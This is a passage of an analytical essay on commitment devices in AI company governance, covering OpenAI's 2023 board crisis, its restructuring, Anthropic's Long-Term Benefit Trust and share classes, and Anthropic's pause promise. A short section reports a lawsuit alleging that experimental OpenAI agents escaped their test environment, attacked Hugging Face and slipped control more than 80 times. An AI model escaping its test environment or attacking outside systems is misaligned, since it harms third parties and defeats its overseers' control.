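In *When Commitment Fails*, the economist Anett John studied an account at another Philippine bank that required regular deposits, with a penalty for missing them that clients set themselves. Her sample was about 900 people, and roughly a quarter of those offered the account accepted. It raised average savings about four times as much as an account that only restricted withdrawals, but 55% of the clients who opened it defaulted and paid the penalty. John attributes this to many clients choosing a penalty too weak to overcome their impatience. People who seemed fully aware of their own bias were less likely to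 sign up, probably because they could see that the contract would not bind them.

These clients resemble the founder in the earlier example who thinks a fine of 0.6 will stop him but needs one of more than 1. They knew they had a problem and acted on it, yet many ended up worse off than if they had done nothing. A founder who designs her own restrictions could easily make the same mistake, and she might not notice because she is pleased to have any restrictions at all.

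Other evidence casts doubt on whether accepting a commitment shows self-knowledge. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 1,248 members of a gym, who could swap an unconditional payment for one of the same size that they would receive only if they went often enough. Many accepted, and they exercised more as a result. But about half of those who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one that paid only if they went less often.

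It is hard to see how someone could need protection from both too little exercise and too much. Some members were probably unsure what the contracts were worth, and some may have liked the idea of accepting a challenge. Whether members accepted a contract had little relation to how time-inconsistent they were or thought they were. Giving some members information that made them more aware of their own bias reduced their demand for the contracts. Accepting a contract is therefore poor evidence that people understand their own weaknesses, and a founder who signs a safety commitment may not understand hers.

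### From savers and smokers to founders

The trials show that locks and penalties can change behaviour, and that people often choose them badly. Their success rates are harder to apply to a founder. Of every 100 smokers offered the contract, about 11 signed, and fewer than four of those passed the first test. This is a good result for a cheap programme, because those who signed and failed lost about $11 or less on average and could try again. Giné and colleagues cite research suggesting that even a failed attempt makes a smoker more likely to quit eventually. A founder deciding about a catastrophically dangerous model may not get a second attempt. A device that holds a third of the time would still be better than nothing, but she should not treat having it as a reason to build the model.

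High stakes also make penalties harder to design. The smokers' deposits were about 20% of a month's income. A comparable sum would mean little to a founder with billions in shares, and a fine on the company would fall mostly on its other shareholders. A fine large enough to stop a very profitable launch might ruin the company, and its employees and investors would all press for a waiver.

The researchers could also check compliance exactly. The bank could read an account balance or a test strip, and could ask for a hospital bill. No comparable test can certify that a model is safe, and nobody certifies that a rival has become reckless. A founder can more easily persuade herself that she is keeping a commitment when it is vague.

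The bank's incentives also helped the commitments hold. It gained when savers left their money on deposit, and it had nothing to gain from letting a smoker out of the contract. An AI company's investors, however, usually gain when the company releases its model.

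## Who enforces the binding: OpenAI's nonprofit board

Odysseus's crew could refuse to untie him because the ropes held only him, and they had good reason to refuse, since they would have died with him. A founder who hands a decision to others needs them to be just as able and willing to say no. OpenAI had a nonprofit board with the legal power to dismiss any of its founders. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within five days.

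In a 1997 paper, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. A manager can lack real authority for two reasons, and both applied to OpenAI's board. In Aghion and Tirole's model, she may know so little that she accepts whatever her better-informed subordinate proposes, which gives him the real authority. A well-informed manager can also lack it if she cannot make her decision last because the people it affects can leave.

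### What the board could do on paper

The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., controlled the for-profit subsidiaries that sold equity to investors and gave equity to staff. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that the nonprofit's directors had no shareholders to answer to and owed their duties to the charity's purpose. If they neglected that purpose, normally only a fellow director or the state attorney general could sue. Investors had accepted capped returns, and OpenAI advised them on its website to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

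Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, testified in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's unsuccessful lawsuit against OpenAI. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said that OpenAI had been "structured to resist pressure from investors", but that this required its leaders to keep the board informed. By 2023, she said, the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". They had the formal authority to restrain Altman but depended on him for much of the information they needed to use it well.

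### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November, four directors voted to dismiss Altman, and none voted against. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Helen Toner, one of the four, testified that there was no single cause. She described a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight (Fortune, 2026).

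Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and another of the four, had written a report on Altman at the other directors' request. According to Piedmont Exedra, he accused Altman in the report of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment not conducive to developing safe AGI. The board was therefore removing someone who, in its view, made oversight impossible, rather than blocking a particular launch. The episode is better evidence of whether the board could overrule the chief executive than of whether it would have stopped a dangerous model.

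Greg Brockman, the board's chair until that day, left with Altman. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports that the two men were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Talks about bringing Altman back broke down on Sunday. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then hired both men before the markets opened on Monday (Fortune, 2023). Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he feared a mass departure of staff. According to Courthouse News, he also wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI.

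Microsoft offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI. About 700 of the 770 employees threatened to accept, according to Fried and Reiter's 2026 paper on mission guardians, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. The board then voted to reinstate Altman.

The employees had a lot of money at stake because they had been expecting to sell some of their shares to outside investors. *Amoral Drift* reports that after the dismissal, investors were pulling out and considering valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. After Altman returned, the sale went through in February 2024, valuing the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Threatening to leave also carried little risk, because Microsoft had promised the staff jobs and their shares might have become worthless if they had stayed.

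Money may not fully explain why employees signed. The board gave few reasons for its decision, and even Nadella said he never got a specific one beyond the public statement. Employees who admired Altman and saw nearly all their colleagues signing might have signed even if they had owned no shares. *Amoral Drift* presents its own account of their motives as speculation.

Microsoft also had influence over OpenAI. It had put $13 billion into the company, had a licence to its technology and supplied its computing. Earlier in 2023, Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. During the crisis, Nadella said of OpenAI, "We are below them, above them, around them." He told the court that he was trying to reassure customers, The American Bazaar reports. He also denied demanding Altman's return, although McCauley recalled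 that he wanted to "restore things to as they had been", according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*. Both accounts could be true, since Nadella had little need to demand anything after the job offer.

Even directors who cared only about safety had reason to give in. If they carried on without Altman, most of the researchers would move to Microsoft, which already had the licence and the computers. The same work would continue there with no nonprofit in control, and the board would be left with a nearly empty company. Giving in would at least keep a nonprofit legally in charge. Everyone involved could see that the directors would lose most of the influence they were trying to protect if they held firm.

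Sutskever's change of mind is harder to interpret. He voted to dismiss Altman, then signed the staff's letter and voted to bring him back. He testified that he was afraid the dismissal would destroy OpenAI, and called his reversal "a Hail Mary". He also estimated that his stake in OpenAI was now worth about $7 billion, as ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports. The danger to the company was real, so the size of his stake does not prove that money changed his mind. But he had admitted in 2017 that expected wealth had kept him quiet about who would control OpenAI, and as a board member he was meant to resist that kind of influence.

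Altman helped choose the people who would oversee him next. On 21 November he texted Nadella and two other Microsoft executives about candidates. The exchange became a trial exhibit, and GeekWire has published names from it. Nadella objected to two people because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Altman proposed a board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, the only existing director who would stay on. Altman asked "can you guys live with it?" when Microsoft's president called Summers too "mercurial".

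Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of Nadella's candidates had a background in safety, Nadella said he did not think safety was the problem.

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Altman rejoined it in 2024. Sutskever left the company that May, and OpenAI soon disbanded the team researching how to control extremely powerful AI. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that the new directors had worried her because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones.

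### What the attorneys general could hold OpenAI to

The nonprofit kept its formal authority after Altman's return, but in December 2024 OpenAI proposed to remove most of it. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit would receive a "significant" stake in the company but no longer oversee it.

OpenAI could not settle this with its investors alone, because it had begun as a charity. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit. In OpenAI's case that means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state, even when the nonprofit is incorporated elsewhere. Neither attorney general owned shares in OpenAI, and its investors and staff could not replace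 either official.

In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders asked California to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions". But after prompting from both attorneys general, it dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's oversight. The final restructuring, in October 2025, kept the nonprofit in control and renamed it the OpenAI Foundation.

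Delaware's statement and a memorandum OpenAI signed with the California Department of Justice (2025) set out the company's commitments. On safety and security, its directors must consider only the mission, not investors' financial interests. This is stricter than the usual law for public benefit corporations, which lets directors weigh the two. OpenAI must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards its mission. Either side can take a dispute over the memorandum to a court in San Francisco.

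| Power the nonprofit kept | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| To appoint and remove all the company's directors | Nine of the nonprofit's own eleven directors also sit on the company's board |
| To halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's risk thresholds | The committee that holds this power depends on the company for most of its information |
| To veto a change to the company's mission or a sale of its main assets | The nonprofit's board can consent, after giving California 21 days' notice |
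| To hold the special "Class N" shares that carry the appointment and veto powers | The nonprofit's board can give up the shares |

The last two weaknesses matter most for a Ulysses contract because they let the people who enforce the commitment undo it. The memorandum gives California time to object and a right to information about the proposed change, but not a veto. California could still go to court under charity law.

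The nonprofit also gave up money. It now owns about 26% of the company, and Nadella acknowledged that Microsoft owns more. David Schizer, a law professor and paid expert witness for Musk's lawyers, thought the nonprofit had given up significant value in 2023 and 2025 without properly assessing what it got in return. OpenAI's lawyer answered that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion and asked which part of its mission it could not afford. By December 2026 the Foundation was the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

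The OpenAI Foundation has a respectable reason to dislike a delayed launch, because it is a charity whose wealth depends on OpenAI's value. A founder who has pledged his shares to good causes has a similar reason. The Foundation could remove that reason by selling its 26% stake. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that its Class N shares would let it keep control of the board even if it sold the entire stake.

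Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. The 2023 dismissal was arguably an attempt to do so, but its failure supports his doubt. Although the attorneys general preserved the nonprofit's right to decide, they could not make OpenAI's staff or investors accept its decisions.

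### What changed in 2026

Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June. In July, OpenAI appointed the chief executives of two banks, Nubank and BNY, to both boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connects the appointments with a possible listing in 2027. Fried told Gioino that he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the structure makes it hard to list at a good price.

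In September Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board but not the company's. The only other director who sits on just the nonprofit's board is Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. Christiano's appointment met a requirement of the agreement about six weeks before the deadline, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which a coalition of critics published a year after the deal. The report also lists directors' outside interests. Altman and D'Angelo own equity in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI, and Taylor, who chairs the board, runs one of OpenAI's business partners.

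California's attorney general later sued both the Foundation and the company. In July, experimental OpenAI agents had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents had escaped, that it has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it has refused to give details of all the incidents.

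The attorney general brought the case under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which he could have used against a company with no nonprofit parent. The alleged harm also happened during testing, so a power to halt releases would not have prevented it. The nonprofit's committee can also review how OpenAI develops models, but this helps only if it learns of problems in time. If a state with subpoena power cannot get full answers from OpenAI, a few part-time directors could easily miss something too.

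### Too little, or too much

*Amoral Drift* takes its title from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. In their theory, a bidder offers a high price for a responsible company because he plans to make it more profitable and more harmful. A small shareholder's decision will hardly affect the outcome, so she does not feel responsible for it and sells. Boards that want to keep control therefore adopt the harmful strategy before a bidder can.

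The usual remedy is to give shareholders less power, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. But *Amoral Drift* argues that both companies then created a bigger threat by giving equity to their staff and to the technology companies that supply them. These "superstakeholders" want profits as much as any shareholder and can also cripple the company by leaving, so guardians will do too little. Roberto Tallarita, the legal scholar who first applied the theory to AI companies, wrote soon after Altman's return that even creative governance structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive". He thought governments would have to take responsibility for AI safety.

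Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little, but argue that they may also do too much. Investors cannot dismiss fully independent guardians, and nobody can design a reward for benefiting humanity because the goal is too open-ended. Guardians can therefore take drastic steps that both hurt investors and defeat the guardians' own mission, an outcome Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

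Their first example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect Ben & Jerry's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever gave the partner the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel.

At OpenAI, they argue, the guardians nearly wiped out the investors and probably made the company less safe. Altman stayed, most of the directors who had dismissed him left, and some of the most safety-minded researchers later started competing companies. Fried told Gioino that the result was the opposite of what the directors wanted, though he was not saying they were bad people or had done the wrong thing.

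The harm to investors is easier to establish than the harm to safety. If the directors had done nothing, Altman would still have been chief executive, and they would still have distrusted what he told them. Some researchers might have left anyway, as Anthropic's founders did years earlier without such a crisis. Fried and Reiter also draw on only two failures, and Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes they discuss.

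Both theories fit November 2023, because the board took the most drastic step available and then gave way almost completely. Dismissing Altman threatened everyone's job and shares. Holding back one model for a month would give staff much less reason to revolt, and the directors could do it without risking the whole company. The safety committee's power to halt a release is therefore easier to use than the power to dismiss Altman, even though it looks weaker.

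### Enforcers who can afford to refuse

If the people who must hold a founder to his commitment depend on his company, they can be tempted too, unlike Ulysses's crew, whose ears were plugged with wax. OpenAI described the nonprofit's mission in its employees' contracts, but the employees also owned shares, so obeying the board could cost them a lot of money.

The obvious alternative is to pay staff and suppliers in cash, which young companies rarely have. *Amoral Drift* considers paying employees more shares if the company meets safety goals. But someone would have to measure safety, and the harm might appear only after the shares had been paid out. The paper also discusses a cheap loan that turns into shares if the founders abandon their mission. The new shares would dilute everyone else's, so employees who pushed for a reckless launch would lose some of their wealth. The loan is a clever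 commitment device, but a company that needs billions may not find enough lenders willing to accept a low return.

A board can also prepare for resistance. OpenAI's directors would have been stronger with their own sources of information, a detailed explanation for staff and a successor whom the senior researchers had already agreed to follow. Microsoft could still have hired anyone who disagreed. A founder who wants the board's decisions to hold therefore has to limit the company's dependence on any one partner while he still supports the board. Once the board turns against him, he may use that partner to regain control.

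The attorneys general depended on OpenAI far less than its staff or Microsoft did, though California also had an economic stake in the company. Its memorandum credits OpenAI with thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefits to the state. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists the company's promise to stay in California alongside its concessions on safety. This does not show that Bonta traded one for the other, but a state that wants to keep a large employer is easier to pressure. When OpenAI's founders placed it under charity law in 2015, it had no product, and neither state had any such reason to be lenient.

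## Who can undo the binding: Anthropic's trust

OpenAI's staff and its largest investor defeated the board without changing any of the board's legal powers. A commitment can also end lawfully and quietly if everyone with a say in it agrees to drop it. Parfit's young Russian, for example, can end his arrangement by persuading his wife to cancel it.

### Why cancelling can be easy

Economists call this problem *renegotiation*. It can undo even a well-chosen penalty, such as the $5,000 that Schelling's house buyer would forfeit to a third party for paying more than $16,000. Suppose the seller holds out for $18,000. If the sale falls through, the third party gets nothing, so he should be willing to release the buyer from the penalty for $500. The buyer then gets a house worth $20,000 to him for $18,500 in total, and all three are better off than with no sale. A seller who expects this has no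 reason to lower his price.

In 1990, Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole analysed a similar difficulty with managers' bonuses. An owner offers a manager a bonus that depends on results, so that the manager will work hard. Once the work is done, but before the results are known, the bonus only exposes the manager to luck. Both sides would then gain by replacing it with a fixed salary, and a manager who foresees this has less reason to work hard.

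A commitment that its parties can cancel together therefore protects only against a party who cannot persuade the others. In an AI company, the outsiders whom a dangerous model might hurt are not parties. A founder who wants to protect them can make cancellation require the consent of somewho gains nothing from it, or of so many people that their consent is hard to get. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust uses both methods, but its designers also left a way to bypass the trustees.

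### The trust's powers

The trust's power comes from Class T stock, which Anthropic created when it closed a fundraising round in 2023. The trust now holds a single Class T share, which pays nothing, never expires and carries no vote on ordinary shareholder business, but lets the trustees elect and remove some of the company's directors.

At first the trustees could elect one of five directors. According to Morley and colleagues, that number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. The board has since grown to seven members, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026.

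The trust can have the right to elect a majority of the board without having a majority on it. One of its directors resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and the investor Yasmin Razavi. The charter then in force let the chief executive break most ties, so for more than four months Dario Amodei could have decided most votes on which the two groups split. The trustees could have ended this at any time by filling the seat.

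The trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, according to the company's stock market filing (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026). Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but the trust would normally have to act through the directors it elects. The law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer even to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. The trustees' strongest leverage is probably the threat that their directors will replace the chief executive, the drastic step that failed at OpenAI.

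The trustees are better protected than OpenAI's old board against having information withheld from them. Morley and colleagues describe an agreement that lets the trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, for example to keep customers' information confidential or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major actions. loops gives the example of transferring a sufficiently capable model. These rights help most when the trustees already know what to ask about. An executive who has convinced himself that a model is safe may sincerely see nothing to report.

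### Who chooses the trustees, and who can sue them

Anthropic chose the first trustees. The serving trustees now choose new ones by majority vote, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Frazier called the reliance on so few people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

Zinner adds that the trustees must notify the board's nominating and governance committee before appointing a new trustee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company". Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls its board, and it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The trust's control of the board thus allows a founder to learn in advance who will join the trust. She can object to a candidate, but these rules don't give her a veto.

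Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. Morley and colleagues say this ensures that trustees are often reassessed by their peers. It also lets a majority quickly drop a colleague who has become erratic or merely inconvenient. Governors of the US Federal Reserve, by contrast, can serve for 14 years, partly so that politicians cannot easily punish them for unpopular decisions. Anthropic's trustees are at least reappointed by one another rather than by the company.

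One of the four serving trustees, Ben Bernanke, used to chair the Federal Reserve. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the other three as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was vacant when Anthropic went public. Bernanke joined in the summer of 2026 and Stubbs in October, so half of the serving trustees had served for only a few months.

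Anthropic gives its trustees no equity or share of its profits, but none of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Trustees without a background in AI safety may have to rely on the company's own researchers to tell them when a model is dangerous.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is also legally unusual. Most trusts have beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees neglect them and can sometimes agree to end the trust. This one is a *purpose trust*, which exists to pursue a goal, so it has no beneficiaries who could agree to abandon that goal or sue to defend it. The trust agreement instead lets the company enforce the trust, along with groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. Morley and colleagues mention no enforcer outside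 the company and its investors.

Anthropic's trustees must ensure that the company balances profit with its mission and the interests of people affected by its actions. OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general requires its directors to ignore investors' interests when they decide about safety. The published descriptions of Anthropic's trust contain no equivalent rule, so a stockholder could accuse very cautious trustees of giving profit too little weight.

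### Three ways to amend the trust

According to Morley and colleagues, the same rules govern material changes to the trust agreement, the charter and the main contracts between the trust and the company.

| Who must agree | When they can act |
|---|---|
| The trustees and the stockholders | At any time |
| The trustees and the company's directors | Until the trust can elect a majority of the board |
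| A supermajority of stockholders, without the trustees | At any time, but the required majority grows over the years |

Letting the trustees and directors change the new arrangement by agreement was a convenient way to correct mistakes. It would have become dangerous later, because trustees who could elect most of the directors would be negotiating largely with their own appointees. On the terms Morley and colleagues describe, this option ended when the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the directors.

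The stockholders' power to act alone matters most for a Ulysses contract. Morley and colleagues call it "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees' actions, but do not say how large a majority the stockholders need.

In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety commitments, argued in a LessWrong post that this gap might make the trust powerless. Outsiders did not know the threshold or how much of the voting stock the largest investors held. If a few large investors could easily reach the threshold, the trustees could use their powers only in ways those investors would tolerate. Stein-Perlman wanted Anthropic to publish the documents that would settle the question, and he did not claim to know that the threshold was low.

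According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, overruling the trustees before November 2025 required either 75% of voting power or majorities of the founders' and investors' stock. If that is right, the founders and investors together could have overruled the trustees without anyone else's support. This is weak evidence, and the terms have since changed.

According to loops, the charter contained no such override as of October 2026. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several other classes. He inferred that any power to override the trustees must be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished on 7 October. A voting agreement that appeared to include the trust, and might limit which directors it could elect, was also unpublished. Stein-Perlman's question was therefore still open more than two years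 later, and less than three weeks before Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public.

### The founders' share

Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed its S-1 registration statement. Financer's *Anthropic IPO* reports that its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November at an offer price of $83. The company now has five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
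|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of four of the seven directors | None |

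In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders had never had extra voting power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a new share for the founders that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of every director the trust does not choose, and that cannot be diluted by issuing more stock. A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) kept the same division of power.

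Before the listing, investors with preferred shares elected one director. The general vote now fills all three seats that the trust does not fill, and the founders hold a majority of that vote. The listing therefore moved one seat from the investors' control to the founders'.

The founders have to act as a group. Seven people own the company that holds the Class F share: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. If most of them cannot agree on how to use it, its votes generally follow the way the Class A shares have voted. No single founder can therefore control the company through this share. Sutskever and Brockman feared that one founder would gain such control at OpenAI in 2017. But if founders who oppose a risky proposal cannot win a majority of the group, the decision passes to the ordinary shareholders, and investors may approve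 it.

The founders' 50.1% of the vote lapses only after there have been fewer than three of them left for 90 days. If three remain, two of them could direct it. The founders also keep this power when they give their wealth away. Lichtenberg calculates that they could part with 98% of their shares and still have a say over the controlling vote.

Once the founders' share is gone, the board will divide into three similar-sized groups with staggered three-year terms, which slows down anyone trying to take over the board by buying shares. The trust will keep its own share, and Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic from then on. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust's share passes to a holder who isn't bound by the mission. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

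### Who can overrule the trustees now

Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. The filing's cover page is consistent with this, because it describes a new class of employee stock that votes only on "certain limited matters". Popular AI describes these matters as specified protections. The cover page does not list them or state the majority needed for an override, so it does not confirm how the founders and employees would overrule the trust.

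If Mowshowitz is right, the listing made the trust safer from investors and more exposed to insiders. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of the company, but their Class N shares cannot vote on general matters. The public's shares can never outvote the founders' share. Suppose an override needed 75% of the general vote. Investors could never reach that alone, because everyone except the founders' company would have only 49.9%. The founders would start with 50.1% and need about half of the remaining votes.

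Employees' consent is an obstacle when employees and founders disagree. Many people joined Anthropic because of its mission, and some might refuse to weaken the trust to speed up a launch. But employees with shares also gain from a successful launch, and they work for the people who would ask for their votes. At OpenAI in 2023, about nine in ten employees sided with the chief executive against the board.

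A fair defence of the founders' share is that their majority stops a hostile buyer from taking over the board seats that the trust does not fill. A company that sells stock to the public gains thousands of owners who never agreed to its mission and can sell their shares to someone who opposes it. Without the founders' special votes, a determined buyer could eventually take all of those seats and then try to change the trust itself. In the S-1, Anthropic calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That is a reason to trust their later judgment, which a Ulysses contract assumes may be unreliable.

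### Should there be a failsafe at all?

Trustees can do harm too, and Fried and Reiter argue that the guardians of Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI did. According to Fortune, only three companies, including Anthropic, have ever let such guardians override investors. Morley and colleagues call Anthropic's trust "a kind of modest experiment", and it makes sense to keep a way to end an experiment that goes badly.

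A failsafe can even make the trustees more useful. Investors may be more willing to accept strong trustees if they know that someone can remove them in an emergency. Trustees who know they could lose their powers by taking a drastic step may also choose a smaller one, such as asking for another month of tests. But the failsafe could weaken the trust even if nobody uses it, because trustees might become too timid to refuse anything that matters.

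The case for requiring a supermajority depends on why stockholders might want to overrule the trustees. If each of a hundred equal stockholders independently had a 60% chance of favouring an override, 75 of them would almost never favour it at once. But when the trustees delay a very profitable model, stockholders do not decide independently, because the delay lowers the value of everyone's shares on the same day. Nearly all the stockholders may then want it to end. Raising the threshold from 75% to 85% therefore protects well against a temporary faction, but much less against a temptation that all the voters share.

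On the terms Morley and colleagues describe, stockholders also do not have to prove that the trustees have made a mistake. Germany's fiscal rule allows extra borrowing only in specified emergencies, whereas a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust simply because it was working as intended. Under a better failsafe, a court or another outsider would have to confirm that the trustees had abused their powers or abandoned their purpose before stockholders could change the trust. The outsider might also make mistakes, and a court could take months.

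An easier improvement would be a long wait, such as six months, between the vote and its effect. The delay would seldom do much harm if the trustees had become permanently incompetent, but it would prevent stockholders from removing them in time to save a particular launch. The trustees could use those months to explain publicly what they had refused to approve.

### Whose temptations the trust blocks

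The trust and the founders' share protect Anthropic well against investors who want to replace its directors. If Anthropic acts cautiously for a quarter, shareholders who object cannot elect a new board. Anthropic warns buyers that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

Investors can still apply pressure without votes. Zinner reports that Anthropic has committed roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026. Some of its suppliers are also shareholders, and their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Zinner cautions that having these rights does not mean any supplier has used them to press Anthropic. But a company with such large bills has a strong reason to keep its revenue growing, and the trustees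 cannot change that by electing different directors.

The arrangement also protects fairly well against a successor. A chief executive hired from outside would not automatically gain any part of the founders' share. The trust could fill most of the board's seats, and the new chief executive probably would not have helped choose the trustees. This protection is useful even if today's founders never yield to temptation, because they may retire before the most dangerous decisions have to be made.

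The trust restrains the founders' own temptations least. The founders chose the first trustees and hold a majority of the general vote, and the company's leaders have a say in later appointments. If the trustees refused a launch that the founders believed was safe, the founders might be able to overrule them with the help of employees who also thought it was safe.

Founders who wanted to strip the trust of its powers would at least have to do it openly. A founder can talk himself into an early launch in private without anyone's permission, but to weaken the trust this way he would have to win over other founders and probably many employees, then explain himself to the public. Most small lapses are not worth that much trouble, but a launch that could decide which company leads the industry might be.

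## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. The policy was easier to change than the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, because Anthropic wrote the policy, ran the tests that triggered it and needed only its own board's approval to revise it. Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026, without ever having had to pause training because of it.

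### The promise and its exceptions

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into "AI safety levels", loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. The rules had an if-then form. For example, if a model could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, Anthropic had to have security that criminals were unlikely to get past. It could release the model only after experts had tried to get dangerous help from it and failed. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

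If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would "pause the scaling" of its models, delay their release, or both. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so. In a footnote, it wrote that another company's dangerous model would not excuse a dangerous model of its own, since that reasoning leads to a "race to the bottom". Anthropic would substantially loosen the rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with AI, and only in consultation with governments.

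Anthropic advertised the promise in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies. The statement describes the pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and stresses that the company was adopting the policy "unilaterally".

The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), still opens with "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but it has a wider escape clause. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without "equivalent" protections. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate. This exception required only a less careful competitor, which an AI company can expect to have most of the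 time, whereas the 2023 exception required a bad actor and an imminent disaster.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and made holding back depend on rivals from the start.

| Version | When Anthropic promised to hold back | When it could go ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|
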